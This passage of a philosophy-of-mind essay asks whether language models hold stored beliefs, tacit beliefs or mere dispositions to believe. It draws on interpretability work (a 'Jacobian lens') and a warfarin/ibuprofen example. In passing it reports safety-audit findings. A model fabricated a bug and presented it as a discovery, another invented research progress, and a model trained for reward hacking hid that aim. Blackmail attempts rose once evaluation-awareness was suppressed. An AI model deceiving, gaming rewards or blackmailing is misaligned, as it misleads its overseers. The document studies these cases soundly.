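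The same question arises when researchers find a direction in a model's activations that they label "danger". Suppose it is active while the model reads the patient's message. Danger may just be the topic, as it would be if she wanted help with an essay on drug safety. She may have said that she is afraid of ibuprofen, and the model may be representing her fear. Or the model may have taken the danger to be real. Researchers can't tell which from the direction alone, because it represents a concept, while the model accepts or rejects a proposition about this patient. If the dispositional analysis is right, they also have to change the representation and see what else changes.

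### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that are available for report in Anthropic's Claude models. They reasoned that a representation is available if, averaged over many contexts, it makes the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

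To find such representations, they ran the model on 1,000 passages of text. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activations h at one token t would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later one, t′. They then averaged the results into a single matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over passages and over all positions with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step, which turns activations into a probability for every token:

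lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the matrix that converts them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The method averages over many passages because a single passage would mix what the model is generally ready to output with how it is using a concept in that passage. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of an activation that a small number of the lens's word directions can account for. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

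The lens can detect words that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

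The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They built representations of concepts by other methods, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the parts separately. They did this in a test of report, where the model had to name something it was thinking of, such as a sport, and in a test of reasoning, where it had to work out an unstated step, as in the spider example.

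| What the researchers swapped | Report: new word in the top five | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the test of report and 10–15% in the test of reasoning, but it had most of the effect. So an ordinary probe on whole activations, like the one that detected hazards in the triage study, may draw mostly on the part outside the J-space, which has little effect on what the model can report.

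Information outside the J-space can still guide behaviour. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same kind of swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count was therefore active in both tasks but available for report only when the model was asked about it.

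The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "drug interaction" would show up at best as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together, so "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding" could appear whether the model had represented that the combination would make this patient bleed or that it would not. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and swaps often fail. In one test, replacing one concept with another, such as France with China, changed answers as expected in only 76 of 192 trials. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models, although they have released their code and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

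### An overdose that the user did not ask about

Gurnee and colleagues give an example close to the warfarin case. A user says they took Tylenol and all the pain is gone. In one version the dose is 1,000 mg, which is standard, and in the other it is 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The researchers read Sonnet 4.5's activations at the word "is", before the user had made any request. The top words included "safe" and "safely" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

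The topic is the same in both versions, and the user expresses no fear in either, so neither topic nor expressed fear can explain the difference. The base model had learned from the same kind of text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. At the same point, its top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. This suggests that the assistant was assessing the user's situation as it read, and that its words did not reflect only an association between large doses and warnings in the training text. Researchers could test whether the assistant relied on that assessment by replacing "unsafe" with "safe" and checking whether it stopped urging the user to get help.

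Comparisons like this are needed because merely mentioning a concept can activate it. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy out an unrelated sentence, naming a concept earlier in the prompt was usually enough to bring it into the J-space. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept added little, and telling it not to think about the concept had about the same effect as just mentioning it. If the patient wrote that her sister thinks ibuprofen is dangerous, "dangerous" would probably be active whether or not the model agreed with the sister.

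Other results show that the J-space can reflect what a model has concluded. In one test, the prompt named two strategies, repeating the last choice and switching to the other option. The lens strongly showed only the one that fit the outcome the model was given, and swapping their representations reversed the model's choice. This is better evidence of acceptance than a high reading alone, because the representation went beyond what the prompt mentioned and determined the model's choice.

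An active representation may not be about the current conversation. The researchers examined a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide that aim. Even when a user asked "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's response. A medical chatbot might similarly represent danger in every conversation. Researchers studying the warfarin case would need to compare the patient's message with a version that replaces warfarin with a drug that is safe with ibuprofen.

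### Suspicions that the text left out

In some of Anthropic's safety audits, something like a suspicion was active in the model but its answer didn't mention it. One example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports Anthropic's safety tests of the model. The model had chosen to look up recent research on how AI systems work inside, and the auditor gave it fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its team in that field and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply and described research progress that it had made up. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at a point within the fake results and found "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". They conclude that the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it with planted text and left the results out for that reason. The readout is good evidence that the model recognised the attempt,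 but weaker evidence of why it left the results out.

In another example, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model looked for a bug in a piece of software, failed to find one, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. This suggests the model represented the bug as fake while creating it. The example doesn't show whether that representation affected what the model did next.

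Evidence for suspicions of being tested comes from an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and related words, it wrote this in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before.

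This is close to what we would expect if the model had accepted that the scenario was a test. Removing the representation changed what the model said about its situation and what it did in consistent ways. In the altered runs where it attempted blackmail, it treated the shutdown as a real threat. But it still refused in 167 of 180 runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong regardless of its situation, so its suspicion explains only part of its good behaviour. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show how much of the change came from removing this particular content.

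A model can leave an objection unstated even when it seems to represent one internally. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced option.

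Written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what a model represents. The spider example shows that a model can complete a step of reasoning without writing it down. Written steps can also replace some silent ones. When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its ability to solve maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. So a reader is more likely to see steps that are too hard for the model to do silently, and the link between warfarin and bleeding may be too easy to need writing down.

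### The warfarin case in each sense

If "occurrent" means only active, the model may well have had an occurrent representation of the danger to this patient as it read her message. The Tylenol example shows that a model can register a danger before anyone asks about it. The warfarin case is harder because the danger comes from combining warfarin with ibuprofen, and neither drug is alarming on its own. If a reading changed when "warfarin" was replaced by a drug that is safe with ibuprofen, that would be good evidence that the model had linked the danger to the combination. To show that this was an occurrent belief, researchers would also need evidence that the model was disposed to treat the danger as real.

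It is less clear that the danger was available to reasoning and report. It may not have been in the J-space when the patient asked only about the dose. Asking whether the two drugs were safe together could still have brought it there, as the question about line length brought in the count. The model might not have needed the J-space to give the usual adult dose, since Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do some simple recall without it.

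There is also evidence that what a model would say if asked can shape how it reasons when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reporting the results of tasks in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. The training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. A model trained to explain drug interactions when asked might therefore be more likely to think of them when giving a dose. But this prediction about training doesn't show that the danger was available to the model in the warfarin case.

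If "occurrent" means conscious, there is no good reason to say that the model had an occurrent belief. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and Hugging Face concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has them nor that it doesn't. The closest observable counterpart to a conscious thought would be a sentence in the reasoning text such as "she takes warfarin, so ibuprofen could make her bleed". It would be strong evidence that the model had considered the danger. Some philosophers hold that blame for an omission requires an occurrent belief, and if they are right, that evidence matters. But the sentence would not show that the model accepted what it wrote, because the next one might dismiss the risk on the grounds that her dose of warfarin was low.

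## Stored belief, tacit belief and the disposition to believe

When someone agrees with a claim the moment you put it to her, she often believed it already, and her memory supplied the answer. But she may have noticed the fact, or worked it out, only because you asked. In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes a dispositional belief, which memory can supply, from a mere disposition to believe.

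### Remembering an answer and noticing one

Palermos recounts an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers in which Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and starts walking. Most people would say that even before she consulted her memory, she believed the museum was there.

A woman telling a story in a restaurant may be so excited that she doesn't notice how loudly she is talking. If a friend asks whether she is being too loud, she will say yes at once and lower her voice. She answers as readily as Inga would, but she had no answer in memory and got it by attending to her own voice. If she had already believed she was too loud, she would presumably have lowered her voice before her friend asked.

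Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, uses two of Audi's terms to distinguish dispositions. Realization conditions are the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself, and constitutive manifestations are what happens when it does. For a fragile glass, the conditions involve pressure and the manifestations involve breaking. For the dispositions that interest Byerly, the conditions are mental states, such as experiences and other beliefs, and the manifestations are attitudes, such as belief and disbelief. For example, he is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat when he has the visual experience of one, and to believe *q* when he believes both *p* and *if p then q*.

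A disposition of this kind can exist without the belief it would produce. Byerly has the disposition about cats even in a room with no cat, where he doesn't believe he is seeing one. Inga's belief about the museum also shows itself only in certain circumstances, but it has different effects, such as leading her to walk towards 53rd Street, give a friend the address, or infer which bus to take. *The Dispositional Analysis* recalls Frank Ramsey's view that in coming to believe a proposition we add it to our stock of premises. Inga had the museum's location in her stock before she heard about the exhibition, whereas the storyteller added the loudness of her voice to hers only when her friend asked.

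Nobody observes inactive beliefs in memory, so philosophers need a reason to think that beliefs persist there. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, gives the usual reason. You put your phone in your pocket, think about other things for an hour, and reach for it when it rings. You believed it was in your pocket at the start of the hour and at the end. It is simpler to suppose that you kept the belief than that you lost it and formed it again. This reasoning doesn't apply to the storyteller, who had not held the belief before.

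Frise then argues that memory rarely works in the way this explanation assumes. When information enters memory, the mind discards much of it, extracts the gist and combines that with what is already there. The information changes again as it settles into long-term memory, and again when it is retrieved. For example, people who study a list of related words often "remember" a word that names the theme of the list but wasn't on it. A leading question can add details to what a witness recalls. Whether a person accepts what she retrieves also depends on how confident she feels at the time.

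Frise concludes that if representationalism is true, people have no stored beliefs, or at most a few about well-memorised facts. Memory keeps fragments from which a person can build a representation with the right content, but being able to build it gives her only a disposition to believe. Frise rejects the reply that being able to represent something through memory counts as representing it, because memory also enables us to represent many things we have never thought of, and it would be absurd to say that we believe all of those.

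His evidence is strong against the idea that memory keeps exact copies, but weaker against stored belief in general. Inga's memory may hold the address in a form unlike a sentence, but it holds the address because she once learned it, and she recalls the same street whether she wants to visit the museum, direct a tourist or check a map. Most of the novel thoughts that memory makes possible were never learned in this way. A representationalist could use that difference to count the address as stored, but would have to give up the requirement that a stored belief keep its content in finished form.

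### How few beliefs a person could have

Audi's distinction lets us explain many ready answers without supposing that the person already believed them. Frise lists him among the philosophers who think we should posit beliefs because they help explain what people do and experience. On that principle, we should be reluctant to posit a belief where it explains nothing. The storyteller's hearing and her friend's question already explain why she says yes. An earlier belief that she was too loud would add nothing, and would make her behaviour before the question harder to understand.

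Functionalism provides a similar reason to doubt that people believe every obvious consequence of what they believe. Functionalists define mental states by their typical causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often say that one cause of a belief is reflecting on other beliefs from which it straightforwardly follows. If reflection causes someone to form the belief, she didn't have it before she reflected.

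Perhaps she still ought to have had the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Zangwill holds that part of the essence of belief is that anyone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, should believe Q. But people don't always believe what they should. You can fairly criticise someone for not drawing an obvious conclusion only if she hasn't drawn it, so the fact that she is committed to the conclusion doesn't show that she believes it.

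### Beliefs that nobody stores

The best case for tacit belief comes from propositions too obvious for anyone to bother considering. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) describes Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would readily agree to each proposition, be surprised to learn it was false, and implicitly rely on it in what she does. As with beliefs about the number of planets, her memory cannot hold a separate entry for each one.

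The problem arises even if the number of beliefs is finite. Cynthia's beliefs about the beer could vary in location, price, brand, number and other respects. If there are nine such respects and ten options for each, there are a billion combinations. Even if she stored only 1% of them, she would have ten million representations about the beer in one fridge.

Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which a person explicitly stores, from tacit beliefs, which depend on them. Suppose Cynthia has stored the content that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. From this and her other knowledge, it easily follows that the door holds fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager, that there is beer in the fridge, and that there is cheap beer in the kitchen.

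Someone who prefers to attribute few beliefs to people can say that Cynthia is merely disposed to believe these things. But although she and the storyteller are both ready to agree, only Cynthia was already treating what she would agree to as true. She would be surprised to find a million beers in her fridge, as we would expect if she already believed there were fewer. The storyteller might be surprised to learn that she was talking too loudly, although she would agree as soon as she listened.

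### What a definition of tacit belief has to exclude

From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, Hartry Field, William Lycan, Mark Crimmins and others wrote about the problem of tacit belief. A good definition should count Cynthia's belief about a million beers without counting everything a person could be brought to accept. Three conditions are worth comparing. Each applies to a person S who has no stored representation of the proposition P:

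- **Ready agreement:** S tacitly believes P if and only if S would agree to P at once on considering it.
- **Swift derivability:** S tacitly believes P if and only if P is swiftly derivable from what S explicitly believes.
- **As-if storage:** S tacitly believes P if and only if S is disposed to act, reason and react much as she would if she had stored P and could easily retrieve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the idea of swift derivability to Daniel Dennett. Crimmins's term "virtual belief", from the title of *Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs* (1992), suits a belief that meets the as-if condition. The table applies all three to Cynthia and to three harder cases.

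| Case | Ready agreement | Swift derivability | As-if storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia: there are fewer than a million beers in the fridge | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it |
| Someone who knows the rule for dividing by 3 but hasn't applied it: 112 is not divisible by 3 | Depends on how quickly she calculates | Believes it | Does not believe it |
| A man who refuses an easy conclusion: his brother will not recover | Does not believe it | Believes it | Does not believe it, or is an in-between case |
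| The storyteller: she is talking too loudly | Believes it | Does not believe it | Does not believe it |

Schwitzgebel gives an arithmetic example. A number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Someone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but unless she spends a lot of time thinking about such things, she doesn't seem to believe it before she has done the sum. If you told her that 112 *was* divisible by 3, she might accept it without surprise. She has only a disposition to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3, so it is wrong to count this as a belief just because she can derive it swiftly.

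In the third case, a man believes that nobody with a certain illness recovers and that his brother has it. He could infer in one step that his brother won't recover, but he refuses to. He makes plans for his brother's next birthday and would sincerely deny that his brother will die of the illness. Swift derivability still implies that he believes the conclusion, because the condition concerns only what follows from his beliefs, not what he would do with the conclusion. Other states can block a disposition to believe, as Byerly observes of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. A viewer's experience inclines him to believe that the lengths differ, but he doesn't form the belief because he knows about the illusion. Fear or hope may block the brother's case in a similar way. The man may believe the conclusion at some level and be deceiving himself, but showing this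 would require evidence beyond the shortness of the inference.

The question itself produces the storyteller's belief. Ready agreement can't exclude that belief, because the condition concerns only what she would say after someone raised the matter. Swift derivability does exclude it, because she got the answer by listening to her own voice rather than from anything she had stored.

What a person can derive also depends on her other beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, imagines Joe, whose fridge is full of Budweiser but who doesn't think that Budweiser is a beer. Only someone who knows that Budweiser is a beer can easily infer from what Joe has stored that there is beer in the fridge.

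Swift derivability also faces a logical difficulty. If a person has stored two contradictory beliefs, every proposition follows from them, since assuming its opposite leads to a contradiction that she already accepts. Schwitzgebel argues that, because this derivation is short, she would arguably count as believing everything. A defender can reply that "derivable" should mean derivable by the sort of inference the person would actually make, and hardly anyone reasons from a contradiction to an arbitrary conclusion. This is a good reply, but it replaces a question about logic with one about how the person tends to think.

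Even with that change, swiftness remains a matter of degree, as Field and Lycan noted. But the boundary does not have to be exact. Many useful distinctions are vague, and Schwitzgebel, citing Audi, allows that the distinction between believing and being disposed to believe is one of them. Misclassifying a clear case, such as the man who refuses to draw the conclusion about his brother, is a more serious fault.

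As-if storage gives the most plausible results in the table, but it creates a problem for representationalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program, discussed by Dennett and Jerry Fodor, that almost always plays to get its queen out early. None of its instructions states or implies this aim. The tendency results from many specific strategies working together. A person's behaviour could likewise fit a pattern that she has never represented and that doesn't follow from anything she has stored. If representationalists say that she has the matching belief whenever her actual and potential behaviour fits the pattern, what she has stored no longer matters, and their theory risks becoming dispositionalism or interpretationism.

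They could avoid this by requiring both as-if storage and some stored representation from which P follows. That would count Cynthia's belief but exclude the other three cases and the emergent pattern. This seems the best available definition for a representationalist, but it leaves open how a tacit belief could explain anything that a stored one doesn't.

### How a belief with no representation can explain an action

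Schwitzgebel argues against what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, a view in the spirit of Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. On this view, rational action results from particular beliefs and desires interacting because of their contents. Suppose Cynthia has invited two friends over and decides not to buy beer. We might say that she believes she has at least three bottles. But if she has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, she has no representation with the content "at least three bottles" that could interact with anything. Her tacit belief therefore seems to play no part in causing her decision, which the stored belief explains by itself.

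One reply is that her mind derives the tacit belief when she needs it. While planning the evening, she infers that there are at least three bottles, and that new representation influences her decision. On this account, the belief is a cause only because she forms it while planning. Before that, she had only a disposition to believe it, as Audi's distinction would suggest.

A more promising reply is that an explanation can be true and informative without naming the exact cause. Suppose a 13-amp fuse blows when a current of 20 amps passes through it. The 20-amp current melted the wire, but it is also true that the fuse blew because the current was well above 13 amps. From that explanation, you can infer that 25 amps would have blown it too. Similarly, from "she believed she had at least three bottles", you can infer that Cynthia would have made the same decision if she had stored the belief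 that there were five or six. Citing the tacit belief identifies what mattered about the stored one. On this account, tacit beliefs can explain actions without being additional causes.

Dispositionalists can reject a premise of the objection by following Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired much later dispositionalism and who did not think a disposition causes its manifestations. On this view, saying that Cynthia acted on a belief places her decision in a larger pattern, which includes what she would say and what would surprise her. Some inner mechanism still produces her decision, but it needn't contain a separate part for each belief.

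Someone's failure to check for a problem doesn't show that she tacitly believes there isn't one, though tacit beliefs may seem especially useful for explaining such omissions. For example, a guest crosses Cynthia's kitchen without wondering whether the floor will hold. We would naturally say he believes it will, though he probably inferred nothing. But he might cross in exactly the same way if he merely lacked the belief that the floor was weak. To show that he has the positive belief, we would need further evidence, such as his surprise if a board gave way or his readiness to tell a nervous child that the floor is safe.

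### Whether core and tacit beliefs really differ

Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists need a sharp distinction between core and tacit beliefs, and that the one they offer is a pseudo-distinction. They ordinarily say that someone who believes P has a representation with the content P. If nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs about the beer are tacit, that description is false in the normal case. In ordinary life, we don't distinguish her core beliefs from closely related tacit ones, and we have no practical reason to.

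He also argues that there is no evidence for the distinction and that it would be hard to test. Perhaps Cynthia has stored "there's beer in the fridge" and derives the fact that it is Lucky Lager from something else, or perhaps the other way around. Researchers might time her answers to questions about each, expecting derived answers to take longer, but the times would also depend on how hard the sentences were to understand. They might also look for activity in brain regions associated with inference, but those regions could be active for many other reasons. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes his alternative as "flexibly minimalist about cognitive architecture", meaning that it makes few claims about how the mind is built.

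The distinction's lack of practical importance is weak evidence against it. Ordinary speakers have no reason to distinguish a phone number someone memorised from one she reconstructs by a rule, although her mind does something different in each case. Whether core and tacit beliefs differ depends on how memory and inference work, and we may ignore the difference when we normally attribute beliefs.

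Representationalists can also look for evidence in how beliefs change. *Against dispositionalism* defends a theory on which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are. If that is right, stored and tacit beliefs should change differently. Suppose Cynthia learns that her roommate has taken all the Lucky Lager. If her belief that there is beer in the fridge was only tacit, it should vanish along with her belief that there is Lucky Lager there, which it depended on. If she had stored it separately, it might survive for a while, and she might offer a guest a beer an hour later.

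Such a lapse would be some evidence, but Schwitzgebel could explain it by habit, as one might explain why Ben drove towards a bridge he had just read was closed. The test would be more convincing if the outdated belief influenced several unrelated inferences as well as one familiar action. In Audi's terms, she would have to use it as a premise.

Psychologists can detect some stored information that a person cannot recall. In an experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone memorises pairs of words, such as "bird" and "truck". Two weeks later she has no conscious memory of most of the pairs, but finds them easier to learn a second time. This result makes Schwitzgebel's pessimism about testing look too strong, although it doesn't show that she believed anything about the forgotten pairs in the meantime, or that researchers could identify the exact content of a stored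 belief.

Representationalists could instead give up the assumption that core beliefs resemble a list of sentences. If part of Cynthia's mind works like a map of her kitchen, one representation may contain the positions of the fridge, the door and the table. A map could therefore account for many related beliefs without a separate representation for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes as an advantage that moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from everything else on the map, whereas changing one sentence leaves the others as they were until someone draws the consequences.

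The map view may also attribute too many beliefs to people. A street map determines which of two routes to the station is shorter, but someone who has memorised the map might not believe that either is shorter until she compares them. Maps also make it harder to explain how people hold inconsistent beliefs, unless those people have several maps that disagree. The map view reduces the number of representations Cynthia needs, but it does not specify which of their consequences she believes.

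Schwitzgebel's criticism succeeds against anyone who claims to know which beliefs are core and which are tacit. Representationalists have a theory that predicts a difference and some idea of how to look for it, but no body of results that shows which beliefs are which. The criticism doesn't affect Audi's distinction, which separates beliefs from dispositions to form them without dividing the beliefs themselves into core and tacit. Schwitzgebel relies on Audi's distinction himself when he says that someone who has not yet done the calculation is only disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

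### When readiness to agree counts as belief

Philosophers who disagree about whether belief requires storage can still agree that quickly answering yes to a question is not enough for belief. Schwitzgebel (2002) considers whether feeling assent when one says P to oneself is nearly sufficient for believing P. He replies that people sometimes feel assent to things they don't really understand or are deceiving themselves about. On his account, no single disposition is sufficient. Most representationalists also require that the answer come from something the person has stored.

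The remaining disagreement is about cases where a person has everything she needs to draw an obvious conclusion but hasn't drawn it. For example, suppose a pharmacist learned years ago that ibuprofen and warfarin are dangerous together. A customer collects her warfarin and buys ibuprofen. The pharmacist knows what both products are but hands them over without a warning. If the customer had asked whether she was at risk, the pharmacist would have said yes immediately.

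The pharmacist has a dispositional belief about the two drugs. If she had already connected them with this customer but forgotten to mention the danger, the customer's question would have made her recall a belief that the customer was in danger. If she had never made the connection, the question would have prompted her to form that belief. Under the swift derivability criterion, she believed it beforehand even in the second case, because the inference was so short. Audi's distinction lets us say that she was only disposed to believe it.

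The second description is better if she would have gone on treating this customer like any other until someone asked. Cynthia's case is different because she was already relying on there being fewer than a million beers in her fridge, though she had never thought about it. When a person's conduct and expectations already fit a proposition, their readiness to agree with it is good evidence that they believed it earlier. It is unresolved whether readiness to agree can ever be enough when their conduct and expectations do not fit.

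## Telling stored belief from a disposition to believe in a language model

As with the pharmacist, it can be unclear when a model reached a conclusion. Suppose the patient in the warfarin case reads the dose and then writes "Am I at any risk?", and the model answers that she could bleed. Her question may have brought out a conclusion the model had already reached, or prompted the model to reach it. The order in which a model processes text lets researchers find out what it had computed before the question arrived, even though it computes each answer afresh from its weights and the text in its context window.

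### What a follow-up question cannot change

In each layer of a model, a mechanism called attention brings information from other tokens into the activations at a given token. In the models behind most chatbots, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If h(t, ℓ) stands for the activations at the t-th token in layer ℓ, then

h(t, ℓ+1) = f(h(1, ℓ), h(2, ℓ), …, h(t, ℓ))

where f is the computation that the layer's weights define. No token after t appears in the formula.

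The patient mentions warfarin before ibuprofen, so when the model processes "ibuprofen", it can use the information that she takes warfarin. It may have combined the two by the end of her message. It then writes the dose, and each new token can draw on everything before it. When she asks whether she is at risk, the tokens of her question can draw on the earlier activations but cannot change them. Many systems keep those activations in memory to save time. A system that discarded and recomputed them would get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences, because the weights and the earlier text have not changed.

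Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this one-way flow matters. They gave 21 small models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. The models could still repeat the options correctly, but they had computed the activations for the options before the passage appeared, so those activations contained no information about which option fitted it. Replacing them with activations from the passage-first prompt raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders.

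If the patient had written "What dose of ibuprofen can I take? I'm on warfarin.", the activations at "ibuprofen" would be the same as if she took no other drug. Researchers would have to look for a conclusion about the combination at later tokens, such as the final full stop.

For a model, "already there before the question" can mean that training left something in the weights, or that the model computed something while processing her message. Information in the weights can also enter the activations. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models recall facts by loading related information onto the tokens that name a subject and retrieving it later through attention. The activations at "warfarin" may therefore carry the fact that combining it with ibuprofen is dangerous before the model has concluded anything about this patient. A conclusion that first appears at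 the tokens of her follow-up question, or in the answer, was not already there in either sense.

### Tests of presence, dependence and new reasoning

The test of presence is whether the conclusion was in the activations before the follow-up question. Researchers would train a probe on the activations at the last tokens of many messages like the patient's. The probe would have to detect that the two drugs are dangerous together, because the activations could represent "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" without representing that conclusion. Researchers could choose the messages so that every drug appears as often in harmless pairs as in dangerous ones, which would keep the probe from succeeding just by recognising alarming words.

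Even if the conclusion was present, the later answer might not have come from it. To test for dependence, researchers therefore alter the conclusion and check whether the answer changes. The follow-up question must not name the drugs again. The patient could ask "Am I at any risk?", which requires the model to use her first message. If she asks "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" instead, the model can answer from its weights and that question alone.

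Deleting the conclusion may not be enough, because the model could work out the danger again from the two drug names and give the same warning. Replacing "she may bleed" with "this is safe for her" and leaving the drug names unchanged would be more informative. If the model then answered that she was fine, its answer would have come from the altered state.

Researchers also have to alter every copy of the information. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, preventing the answer token from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. This was partly because tokens in between had already picked up the question's content, and the answer token could attend to those. A small effect from blocking one path therefore does not show that the model made little use of the information.

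The test of new reasoning measures how much the model has to work out after it is asked a question. Researchers can compare its answer when it must reply immediately with its answer when it can write out its reasoning first. If it warns a woman about ibuprofen only after writing "she takes warfarin, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, so she is at risk", it probably formed that conclusion while writing.

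However, a model may need extra computation just to recall something. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% on one set of mostly simple factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation. When the model was given a short list of related facts it had recalled while reasoning, it regained most of the benefit of full reasoning. These questions usually required no inference. A delay or long reasoning text is therefore weak evidence of inference unless the text contains a step from premises to conclusion.

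### Three constructed patterns of results

The results in the following table are invented. In each pattern, the model has given the usual dose without a warning and would tell the patient about the bleeding if she asked whether she was at risk.

| Constructed pattern | Conclusion present before she asks? | What the later warning depends on | New reasoning | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
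| Conclusion already drawn | Yes | The earlier conclusion: replacing it with "safe" removes the warning | None | Stored belief |
| Conclusion relied on but never drawn | No | The drug names and the stored fact linking them | One short, silent step | Tacit belief |
| Conclusion drawn only when asked | No | The drug names and the stored fact linking them | A step that the model takes only when a question raises the danger | Disposition to believe |

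If the model has already drawn the conclusion, the patient's question retrieves it, much as a question about the museum makes Inga recall its address. That instance of the model has a stored belief about the patient, although the belief is not in the weights and would not be present in another conversation. This classification also assumes that the conclusion plays the wider role of a belief, and that the model uses it in more than one kind of answer.

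The three tests alone cannot separate the other two patterns, because in both the model has stored the general fact and can reach the conclusion from it, and the number of steps may be the same. With a tacit belief, unlike a disposition to believe, the model already treats the conclusion as true when nobody has raised it. Suppose the patient asks for a packing list for a week away, including something for headaches. If the model leaves ibuprofen off the list because she takes warfarin, it already treats the combination as dangerous without being asked about it. If it includes ibuprofen, and would do the same across many such requests, it was only disposed to believe that the combination is dangerous.

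Models are easier to test in this way than people. Asking someone one question may change how she answers the next. But researchers can return a model to the end of the patient's first message, with exactly the same activations, and try a hundred different follow-ups without any of them affecting the others.

Tacit belief is the least secure of the three classifications because the model gave the dose without a warning. That omission is some evidence that the model was not relying on information about the danger, so classifying the belief as tacit would require good evidence from other requests to outweigh it. If the packing lists gave mixed evidence, the model might be an in-between case.

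### Two facts that a model fails to combine

These classifications assume that a model can make the simple inference from the fact about the drugs to the conclusion about the patient. Research on two-step reasoning shows that models can't always make such inferences. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Models often answer such questions correctly when they write out the steps but fail when they have to answer at once.

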